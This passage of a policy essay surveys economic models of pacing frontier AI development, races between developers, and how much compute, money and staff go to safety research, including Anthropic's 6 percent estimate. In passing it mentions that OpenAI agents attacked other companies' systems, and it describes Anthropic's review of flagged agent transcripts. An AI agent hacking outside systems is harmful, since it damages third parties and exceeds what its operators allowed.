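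Customers get no services for the first two and a half years. Gan estimates their loss at 13 percent of the value of five years of services. The figure is this low only because compute keeps doubling, so most of the services would come near the end of the five years anyway. It is hard to imagine a company surviving this without public money, and Gan's measure of services leaves out revenue.

A regulator with enough evidence to rule out any safety research productivity below the fitted value could ask for less. The least demanding plan of this kind would then need 7.5 months of learning, after which capability research would get 21 percent of compute, safety research 40 percent and customers 39 percent. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of their services over five years, but still about half of those in the first two years, and the probability of catastrophe would be 8 percent. Measuring the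 productivity of safety research would be very valuable, even if it did not improve the research.

### Early or late?

Learning first is a good plan only if lessons from early models still apply to later ones. In Gan's model, if half the safety knowledge becomes useless during the takeoff period, the plan needs a productivity of 1.07 times the fitted value instead of 0.69 times.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 2026 working paper by Bostrom, considers timing from the standpoint of people already alive. According to Gan, its basic condition is the same trade-off as in the test above, with delay worthwhile as long as the safety gained by waiting exceeds the danger of waiting. Bostrom also has a version with several phases, in which a later pause can be worth more than an earlier one because stronger models make safety research more productive.

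Gan tests this idea with a 12-month pause in which the research compute goes to safety. Under the basic assumptions, the best time to start is immediately, and the pause cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. The best date stays the same if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff period, and it changes little if half the knowledge is lost. If both happen, the best start moves to about month 9, and the pause cuts the risk to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate start.

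Pausing too early therefore loses three points in this example. Pausing far too late is worse than not pausing at all, because the developer would spend a year with a very dangerous model and have little left to protect. That is a reason, though not a strong one, to lean towards an early pause when the best date is unclear, since the threefold rise is just an example. If Amodei is right that researchers could learn almost nothing about alignment from the models of 2023, the true rise up to now may have been much larger.

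### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

A developer that wants more safety research has to take the compute from something else. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper with the same scenario, the regulator limits how much service customers may lose. In the main case, the limit is 11.5 percent of the services they would get during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth.

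In the first case, all the extra compute for safety comes from customers. Safety's share can then rise from 5 to 14.8 percent, while customers' share falls from 45 to 35 percent and capability research continues as before. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent, or to 51 percent if the developer does most of the safety research early. In that version, safety starts with more than a third of all compute and drops back to 5 percent by the middle of the capability scale. Early research works better because its findings lower the risk for the whole period that follows, and because compute is worth less to customers while the models are weaker. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent.

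Taking the compute from capability research slows development, which gives safety research more time before each new level. In the main case, each unit moved therefore cuts about 25 percent more hazard. But customers lose out too, because they get better models later and wait longer for the end of the takeoff period, when they could have the compute that capability research no longer needs.

The cheaper source therefore depends on how much of the freed compute customers could use. Gan finds that the break-even point is 63.5 percent of all compute:

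- If customers could use more than that after the takeoff period, they should give up the extra compute for safety.
- If they could use less, capability research should give up some as well, because finishing sooner would not benefit customers much.

At this budget, letting the developer cut capability research as well makes little difference to the risk, lowering the probability by at most another 0.9 points under the best rules Gan tested. When the budget exceeds about 30 percent, capability research becomes the better source of further compute in either case, because customers have so little left that each further cut hurts them more.

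The break-even point is also sensitive to how quickly the value of services levels off. If the value levels off faster than Gan assumes, the break-even point moves above 100 percent, so that capability research should contribute whatever customers can use. If it levels off more slowly, the break-even point falls to 43 percent. If capability research already takes more than 64 percent of the developer's compute, little is lost by slowing it, and it should contribute in either case. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. This suggests that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research. But the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the share for research alone could be below 64 percent.

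The productivity of safety research matters much less here than it did for the ceiling. Gan tried ten models of how safety research might work, all of which assumed that it does not advance capability. At the 11.5 percent budget, a fixed division of compute chosen in advance came within 0.15 points of the best fixed division chosen with full knowledge. A regulator can apparently divide a given sacrifice sensibly without knowing how well safety research works. It still cannot know whether the result will be safe, and a 51 percent chance of catastrophe is clearly unsafe.

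Safety work that also advances capability is a bigger problem for such a rule. It changes how much must be given up to follow the rule, and not knowing about it can leave the risk several points higher than necessary.

### How much money is worth spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones leaves speed out of the problem. He assumes that AI will be developed and asks what share of its income a society should spend on making it safer. If s is that share, the best choice satisfies:

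s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is how much people value the rest of their lives, measured in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, and average consumption was about $56,000 a year in 2023, so a life is worth about 180 years of consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent. Spending nearly 2 percent of GDP would be worthwhile even on these cautious figures.

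In Jones's full model, the best policy is to spend more, 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. His baseline assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over that decade. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would cut it from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. When Jones varies the assumptions at random, the best level of spending averages more than 8 percent of GDP, and in most cases it is at least 1 percent. He puts no value on future generations in any of these figures.

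By Jones's formula, the baseline spending of 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years lowers the risk of extinction only from 1 percent to about 0.67 percent. The spending is justified because cutting everyone's risk of death by a third of a percentage point is very valuable. If the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, the best amount to spend can be zero.

Jones's effectiveness and Gan's productivity are the same unknown in different units, and neither of them has data on it. In Jones's model, safety depends on total safety spending, so a richer society can buy more safety with the same share of its income. In Gan's basic model, it depends only on safety's share of compute. Jones also assumes that some risk will remain however much anyone spends, while Gan assumes that safety knowledge can keep halving the hazard indefinitely. Someone who agrees with Jones on both points would have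 more confidence in large safety budgets, but would not expect any budget to make AI completely safe.

### Can faster progress be safer?

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the rate of technological growth that minimises existential risk is typically positive and may well be high. This seems to contradict the case for pacing.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that stagnation is not safe if dangerous technology already exists. If today's technologies gave a society a 0.1 percent chance of destroying itself each year (an invented figure), a society that kept them unchanged for a thousand years would have a 63 percent chance of doing so. Technological progress could help by producing defences, and by making people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. Risk could therefore rise and then fall as a society gets richer, a pattern they call an existential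 risk Kuznets curve, after a similar idea about inequality and pollution. In the 2024 version of their paper, they add that faster progress means less time at each level of technology, including the dangerous ones.

They also consider the danger of the advances themselves, which they call transition risk and which corresponds to Gan's step hazard. In a passage quoted by the commentary blog 2PM in *Strategy* (2026), they write that bringing dangerous experiments forward does not change the total risk unless hazard rises more than in proportion to speed. If doubling the speed doubles the monthly step hazard, the developer faces twice the hazard for half as long, so the total stays the same. If doubling the speed quadruples the monthly hazard, the total doubles. A society facing this steeper risk should limit its speed, although according to the same passage the safest growth rate stays above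 zero as long as there is any state risk.

The steepness of this relationship also determines how harmful it is for progress to build up during a pause. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 points *even if safety research achieves nothing*, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the developer then spends less time at each dangerous level. This result follows from the assumption that step hazard is only proportional to speed. The usual worry is the reverse, and Bostrom, by Gan's account, lists a build-up of unused compute among the ways a pause can backfire. Rushing seems more likely to make each step more dangerous, since a developer in a hurry has less time to test each model before it trains the next. Gan's 4.7 points are therefore weak evidence for pausing without a safety programme.

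Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 result conflicts with pacing less than it seems to, because it is about speeding up technology in general, including defences. Pacing would slow one kind of technology and let work on its safety continue. As Gan points out, they treat technology as moving along a single dimension, while the developer in Gan's model can choose a direction.

They would truly conflict only if safety research could not get ahead of capabilities. If researchers could learn to control strong models only by building them, a slower developer would spend longer with each dangerous model and be no better prepared for the next one. This is a mathematical form of the earlier objection that safety researchers need strong models to study.

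### Speed limits when the developer knows more than the regulator

Gan's regulator can observe how the developer uses its compute, and the risk ceiling requires someone to assess the hazard each month. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, assume that the regulator knows much less than Gan's does. In their model, a company irreversibly scales up a technology that may be good or harmful. The company learns about the dangers both from scaling up and from the passage of time. The regulator may know less than the company does, and it is unsure how the company learns. It knows only that the company is more willing to take risks than society is, because the company bears less of the harm or gets more of the gain.

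Their answer is an adaptive speed limit, a maximum level for the technology that the regulator sets at each date. A company pays a prohibitive penalty if it exceeds the maximum and nothing otherwise. The regulator sets the maximum at the level it would choose itself, given what it knows at the time, and revises future maximums as new information arrives. If early tests go well, for example, next year's maximum can be much higher than this year's.

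Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better result in the worst case, whatever the company knows and however much it likes risk. Their proof uses the fact that a company will stay below the limit only if it sees a good reason to be careful. Since the company likes risk more than society does, society would want to be at least as careful in the same position. The regulator therefore loses nothing by letting the company go slower. They also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only such policy that the regulator would never want to abandon halfway through.

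The basic version of the model covers learning whether a technology is dangerous, but not making it safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo add safety research by letting a harmful technology become safe over time, at a rate that does not increase with the technology's scale. Waiting then gives time both to learn about the danger and to reduce it, and the result still holds.

This differs from Gan's conclusions because the regulators in the two models know different things. Gan's regulator can plan a full year's stop in advance because it knows how danger rises with capability and has a lower bound on the productivity of safety research. Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator has to learn as it goes, and it can learn some of what it needs only by letting the technology grow. They think the 2023 call for a pause "seems premature" now, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught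 people a great deal. Their paper is dated June 2026, a month before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked other companies.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's proof gives the form of the policy but no numbers. To set the limits, a regulator would have to decide how likely the technology is to be harmful and how quickly safety research could fix it, a quantity that nobody has measured. They also leave open who should set the limits and how anyone would enforce them.

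## Models of competition between developers

A developer that would prefer to go slowly may still hurry because a rival could overtake it. The models in the last section mostly left out rivals, but those below include several developers, each choosing its own pace and expecting the others to choose theirs.

### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

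A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The team's "enmity", e, is 0 if it does not mind who wins and 1 if it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a rival. But with n teams, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at:

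s = µ / (e × n), or 1 if this is greater than 1

With µ = 2 and full enmity, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity between teams lowers the 60 percent to 20 percent. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but can lower it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

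This race is more dangerous when teams know each other's positions, because a leader that sees a rival close behind gives up safety to stay ahead. But the teams in this model choose only once, so none can use what it knows to respond to a rival later.

### The prize and the shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends the takeoff model from the last section to three developers. Each uses 5 percent of its compute for safety research, a constant share of its choice for capability research, and the rest to serve customers. One developer will win a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a developer's odds. A developer that is a year ahead of two rivals tied with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all three.

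The developers go faster than is good for them as a group for two reasons. First, a head start helps one developer win the prize at the others' expense, but the group gains nothing because someone wins the prize anyway. Second, a developer that adds to the danger puts all three at risk but counts only its own loss, a third of the total. Economists call such harm to others an externality.

Gan calculates how much another month of delay must reduce the hazard before a developer will accept it. When all three developers follow a common rule, the threshold is 0.25 percent a month, which is the cost of waiting longer for profits. For a developer in a race, it is about 8.3 percent. The shared danger raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 percent, and competition for the prize adds 7.5 percentage points.

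| Scenario | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but arriving early does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no deadline | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The first row is an assumption. It uses the same 18 months and 75 percent as before, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing developers choose to spend 50 percent on capability research. The table therefore cannot prove that competition makes developers hurry. The last row shows the pace that would maximise the three companies' joint payoff, which gives no weight to customers or the public. That pace is close to a complete stop.

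Removing the contest alone lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves. But the contest's share depends on the order of the changes. If each developer first has to count all the danger it adds, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The contest's share averages 65 percent over the two orders. That average drops to 44 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, so the contest is the larger cause only if AI is very dangerous.

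### When one developer slows down alone

If one developer alone adopts the 0.06 percent share, its rivals slow only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as under a common rule. By Gan's formulas, the careful developer would have roughly a 1 percent chance of winning the prize.

Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026, saying that a pause by one company would change who leads without producing the wider deliberation that was needed (Quartz, 2026). *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives a more hopeful account of rivals. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If one firm can convincingly commit to more safety and a slower pace, its competitors should slow down too, according to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers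 work. In Gan's model, rivals' response to a slowdown depends on the size of the prize, and they can even speed up slightly if it is small.

A little evidence comes from real people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned more, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum was 90 percent as when it was 60, contrary to the researchers' prediction. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it when they were behind. These patterns are suggestive at best, because the researchers looked for them only after their main predictions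 had failed and because a setback hurt only the player who caused it.

### The effect of a mandatory safety share

Gan also raises safety research from 5 to 25 percent of compute at every developer, which is the result that matters most for spending ratios. The probability of catastrophe becomes:

| | 5% for safety | 25% for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Developers race | 75.0% | 53.6% |
| Common limit on capability research | 5.8% | 4.1% |

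Increasing the safety share fivefold helps, but limiting speed helps far more, even with safety research still at 5 percent, mostly because it gives developers more time. Gan assumes diminishing returns to safety compute, so five times the share makes safety research only 1.6 times as fast. By the end of a race, developers with the larger share have halved the danger about three times, compared with a little over two times at the 5 percent share. Under the common limit, they have 69 months to learn and halve the danger between eight and nine times at the 5 percent share.

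Racing developers also respond to the rule by going faster. Better safety knowledge makes speed less dangerous, so they raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of compute and finish in about 16 months instead of 18. By Gan's formulas, the risk would have fallen to about 46 percent if they had kept capability research at 50 percent of compute. Speeding up cancels about a quarter of the rule's benefit.

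That response is probably too strong. With 25 percent for safety and 75 percent for capability research, nothing is left for customers, and the developers accept this because customers bring them no revenue in the model. A real company would have to keep serving its customers.

The assumption about learning matters much more. If safety knowledge grew in proportion to safety's share of compute, a 25 percent share would make learning five times as fast. At the original speed of development, the risk would then be about 3 percent, lower than under the common limit in the table. The result is therefore not a general argument against spending ratios, which would reduce risk a great deal if safety research mainly needs compute but only a little if it mainly needs time. Anthropic's remark that safety research has modest compute needs is some evidence that it mainly needs time.

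For the same reason, Gan expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, will not slow the race.

### More developers

In Gan's model, the race takes almost 28 months and the risk is 53 percent with two developers instead of three. With four or five, it takes under 15 months and the risk is 81 percent. Each added developer brings its own compute, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms and still find that more of it goes to speed when there are more firms.

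They also find a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda, quoted by UChicago Harris, explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win. This would explain how an executive can sincerely warn about AI and still build it as fast as possible. It also gives companies a selfish reason to want rules that bind everyone.

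In this model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower risk depends on whether the industry is above or below the critical size. When there are few firms, extra resources can lower risk because firms can spend them on safety as well as speed. A cap on compute could therefore increase risk in an industry with few firms.

Gan finds that immediate publication of capability findings could be an alternative to a common rule. If every developer did this, nobody could get ahead, and each would slow to the pace that suits them all. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

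### When rivals can keep to a slower pace

Firms can cooperate without a regulator because they watch each other and can change course. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can each develop at any speed from 0 to 1. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. Development is safe while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Above it, both face a hazard λ of a disaster that would end all their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

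In the simplest version, λ is the same at any distance above the threshold, and there are three cases for firms that start level with it:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep pacing themselves to the threshold, because racing pays better.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − g)α, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last and unconditional racing cannot.

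With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If g rises to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and a hazard of 0.3, which previously led to a race, is enough to sustain pacing. Faster safety progress helps because firms give up less growth by staying at the threshold. In Gan's model, by contrast, better safety research made developers race harder because it made a given speed less dangerous. Safety spending may therefore encourage restraint or weaken it, depending on whether firms treat safety as a limit they should not exceed or as protection that lets them go faster.

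The leader's choice also depends on where the firms start. If capability is already far above the threshold, the leader prefers to race forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean too much lost growth and too many months of danger. Firms can therefore agree to pace more easily before safety has fallen far behind.

Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that can hide its internal models for long enough can build a lead before its rival reacts. When the hazard is in the middle range, pacing lasts only if the rival's delay in reacting is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with employee-like access, could shorten this delay.

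This is the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found in their model, where teams were safest when they knew nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. The results differ because firms that move repeatedly can respond when a rival speeds up, and the prospect of that response deters the rival from doing so. Frontier developers release models every few months, so the repeated game seems to describe them better, at least until one of them thinks it is close enough to win outright.

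### The race to the top

Competition could also reward safety. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and market forces push others to copy them. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

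This could lower the risk a lot in Gan's model if it made the prize depend less on arriving first. Halving the advantage of a head start cuts the risk from 75 to 49 percent, slightly more than the 25 percent safety share does.

But markets mostly reward safety that customers can notice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models firms that build products on another company's AI model and lose money when the model makes mistakes, such as giving customers bad legal advice. Competition generally makes these firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The company that supplies the model may invest too little, because it does not receive the full benefit. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, where the incentive is probably weaker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed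 or hard to trace, and that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival.

The race to the top has had mixed results so far. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, and such frameworks later became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. But Meta took 17 months to publish its own framework, as the LessWrong post *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out. Pressure to be safer also does not ensure that every developer is safe enough, and one careless developer can undo the others' work when the danger is shared.

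Anthropic's framework originally included a promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready for the next level of capability. In February 2026, the company replaced the framework with a substantially different version. The Wall Street Journal described this as Anthropic scaling back its commitments under competitive pressure. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that this account leaves a lot out but "doesn't seem wrong".

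Amodei acknowledges that leading gives a company more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. The coordinated pacing he now wants would avoid this problem, because companies that slow down together don't have to give up their commercial advantage.

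## Money, people and computing power spent on safety

In the models of the last two sections, the modeller chooses safety's share of compute. Few real figures exist, and the most detailed comes from Anthropic, which published measurements of its own research in September 2026, days after Amodei called for a slowdown.

### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute between July 13 and July 20, 2026. The total excludes compute used to serve customers. In Gan's scenario, safety received about 9 percent of research compute, somewhat more than Anthropic's estimate.

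IT之家 reports that the company calls 6 percent a conservative estimate because it excludes work that improves both capability and safety, as well as the compute used to run safety classifiers, which are models that screen for misuse. Both exclusions lower the figure, which should mildly reassure anyone who suspects AI companies of inflating their safety figures.

Anthropic also gave a figure of 12 percent, but news outlets disagree about what it means. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research used 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute. IT之家 reports that safety made up 12 percent of AI-driven research, which would be double safety's share of research overall. The EconoTimes version seems more likely, because Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents and would need to know their current share to do that.

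Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, which is one reason to measure it. Another is that how a developer divides its compute shows where it is putting its effort, and how that changes.

Data from one week cannot show a change over time, however, and the week may not be typical, because large training runs start and stop and each one alters the total. Suppose safety experiments use 6 units of compute every week. In a week when capability research uses 94, safety's share is 6 percent. If a large training run then ends and capability research drops to 54, safety's share rises to 10 percent without any more safety work. Anthropic's figure also covers a week that ended a day before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked other companies, so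 it predates any change of priorities that followed.

Anthropic made these measurements itself. It calls them prototypes and acknowledges that comparing laboratories would require common methods and independent checks. It plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations monitor figures like these. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that every frontier developer should regularly report how it allocates its computing power and that auditors should verify the reports.

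Outsiders can estimate how much compute a developer has from its power figures, but those figures don't show how much of it goes to safety experiments rather than training the next model. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains how the group estimates how many chips OpenAI's annual power figures could support, given the mix of chips Nvidia sold each year. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute at roughly 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025.

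### What counts as safety work

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an invented example of a company's compute disclosure. Out of every 100 units, the company uses 21 to serve customers, 64 for capability research, 4 for research that has little effect on capability, and 4 for classifiers that check for misuse. The remaining 7 sit idle.

If the 4 units of other research are all safety research, safety gets 4 of 68 research units, or about 6 percent. That happens to match Anthropic's figure. But the company could report a very different number without running a single extra experiment. Suppose, to take the example further, that 1 of the 4 safety units goes to testing models for dangerous abilities, and that 8 of the 64 capability units go to training models to follow instructions. The company then has these options:

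| What the company counts as safety | Share of research compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research without the tests | 4.4% | 3% |
| Safety research with the tests | 5.9% | 4% |
| Safety research with the tests, plus misuse classifiers | 11.1% | 8% |
| Safety research with the tests, plus instruction training | 17.6% | 12% |
| All of these | 22.2% | 16% |

(Where classifiers count as safety, the research total includes them too.)

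Instruction training makes the biggest difference, and it is the hardest to classify because it can make a model both safer and more useful, as OpenAI's training on human feedback did. Dean and Larsen would count all such work as capability research, because they include anything that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also lean toward counting doubtful cases as capabilities work, because they would rather include harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. Their definition is meant for limiting capabilities research, and a company under such a limit would have an incentive to relabel its projects. The most robust definition would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, but they want a narrower one, partly so that a company can use the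 rest of its compute to improve safety.

A definition built for that purpose is less suited to measuring safety effort. It leaves out useful safety work that also advances capabilities. Westover and Sheffield also count some narrow product development as "non-capabilities" work, so a company could report more non-capabilities research every year while its safety team shrank.

Tests for dangerous abilities count as safety work under most definitions, including the one used here. But they mostly measure risk without reducing it. A developer that tests how well its models can hack also learns which training methods make them better at hacking.

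There is a good case for counting misuse classifiers as safety spending, because they protect people directly. But if a company's traffic doubles, it needs about twice as much compute to screen it, so safety's share can rise without anyone learning anything new about safety. A narrow count that excludes classifiers is better for tracking research, and a wide count that includes them is better for judging how much a company spends on protection. It makes no sense to compare one company's narrow count with another's wide one.

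Chip-hours are also hard to compare because chips differ in power. Dean and Larsen would convert all chips to a common unit, such as the equivalent of Nvidia's H100. Otherwise, a company could give its safety team old hardware and still report a respectable share of chip-hours. If safety research gets 6 percent of the chip-hours, but on chips half as powerful as everyone else's, its share of research compute is about 3 percent.

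### From a share to an amount

Multiplying Anthropic's 6 percent safety share by its whole compute bill overstates its safety spending, because the bill also covers serving customers. The bill is estimated at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 (You), so the calculation would give almost $600 million for safety that quarter.

Epoch AI has estimated how spending was split between research and serving customers at Anthropic in 2025, and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Chinese companies had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. The figures for Anthropic are less reliable because they come from reports in The Information that the company spent $4.1 billion on training models and had a gross margin of 40 percent on $4.5 billion of revenue. The margin implies that it spent the other 60 percent, or $2.7 billion, on running models for customers.

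| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
| Inference compute | $2.7 billion | $38 million | $9 million |
| Staff and other costs | $2.9 billion | $134 million | $120 million |
| Research as a share of compute | 60% | 79% | 95% |
| If safety had 6% of research compute, its share of all compute | 3.6% | 4.7% | 5.7% |

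The bottom row is only an illustration, since the 6 percent is Anthropic's and from a later year. Z.ai spent so little on serving customers that safety's share would be nearly the same of either total. If a developer attracts more customers, safety's share of *all* compute will fall even if the developer divides its research as before. A falling share of total compute may therefore reflect commercial success rather than neglect of safety.

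If research still took 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026, 6 percent of that would be about $360 million. With Gan's broader figure of 73 percent, which covers everything except serving paying customers, it would be about $440 million. A figure of around $400 million a quarter is therefore reasonable if the week in July was typical, which is very uncertain.

Six percent of Anthropic's research compute would also be a lot more than in the past. For the whole of 2025, it comes to about $250 million. The company's compute spending grows roughly fourfold a year. If research compute grows as fast, a constant 6 percent means four times as much safety compute after one year and 16 times as much after two. At that rate, safety's share could drop from 6 percent to 1.5 percent within a year without reducing the amount of safety compute.

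The share can also mislead by rising when safety work hasn't increased. In Dean and Larsen's second invented disclosure, pacing cuts capability research to 20 percent of all compute, while customers get 51 percent. If safety research stayed at 4 percent of all compute, its share of research compute would rise from about 6 to 17 percent. Anthropic expects its own numbers to shift if companies coordinate on pacing, and some of that shift would come simply from cutting capability research.

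All these figures leave out wages. Staff and other costs came to about 30 percent of Anthropic's spending in 2025, and Epoch AI could not separate staff costs from the rest. If safety research needs many people and few chips, as Anthropic suggests, much of its cost is in that 30 percent.

### People

About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, roughly 600 of them on technical research and 500 on non-technical work. In 2022, the figures were about 300 and 100. These rough estimates add up the staff at each organisation, so they depend on which organisations are included and how many of their staff are counted as working on safety.

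On these numbers, the technical side grew by about 26 percent a year, far more slowly than compute at the leading companies. If a safety team hired at that rate and kept a constant share of its company's compute while that compute grew fourfold a year, each researcher would have more than three times as much compute every year as the year before. This would greatly help some projects, but it would not let a researcher who spends most of the day interpreting experiments think three times as fast.

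Anthropic's safety compute, at $400 million a quarter, also costs more than the whole field's wages. Even if each of the 1,100 people cost $500,000 a year, which is surely too much for the many who work at nonprofits, the total would be $550 million a year, about a third of what Anthropic spends on safety compute.

The supply of beginners is growing quickly. Research fellowships in AI safety expect 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish in 2026, about twice the number of people in the entire field in 2025. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, so talent does not seem to be lacking. But the field will not triple in a year, because the fellows need jobs and supervision from experienced researchers.

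Headcounts also miss the growing share of work that AI systems now do. To measure this share, Anthropic took about 15,000 model development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Its model Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI was involved. A separate Claude evaluator then rated the work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

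By August, according to IT之家, Claude was leading about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. It was at least collaborating with people on more than 90 percent of the work, and was doing none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude, so these numbers warrant a little caution, but the grading error would have to be enormous to produce such a rise in six months if nothing had changed.

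When Claude runs an experiment, its labour appears in the accounts as compute. A safety team of ten people with thousands of agents may do more than a team of fifty did in 2024, even though a headcount would show a decline. If AI keeps taking over research, safety's share of compute will become a better measure of effort than it is now.

Some safety work still needs people, and they can check only a small share of the material. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' activity each week for further checks. Human reviewers see only the 50 or so with the highest priority, or about one in 2,000. More compute would let the company flag more transcripts or sort them better, but to act on the results it would need more human reviewers or more trust in its automated ones.

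### Charities, governments and papers

Outside the companies, the sums are much smaller. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical safety research in early 2025 and expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months. Anthropic spends that much on compute in about nine hours at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

In 2023, the British government put £100 million into the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute. In 2024, the US Congress provided up to $10 million for the body that is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both were starting grants, so they are a poor guide to the institutes' present budgets. Both institutes put much of their effort into testing companies' models, so anyone who excludes testing from safety research should also exclude much of this money.

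A dollar of safety funding from outside AI companies may do more than a dollar spent inside one. It can pay for researchers who have no stake in a developer's next release, and for people to check the developer's claims. Some estimates of safety spending hide this difference by adding all the money together.

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated that safety research made up about 2 percent of AI papers published between 2017 and 2022. That period ended just as ChatGPT appeared, so the share may be quite different now. Paper counts also leave out research that companies don't publish, and they count a short workshop paper the same as one that reports a year of experiments on a frontier model.

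## Spending ratios proposed and promised for AI

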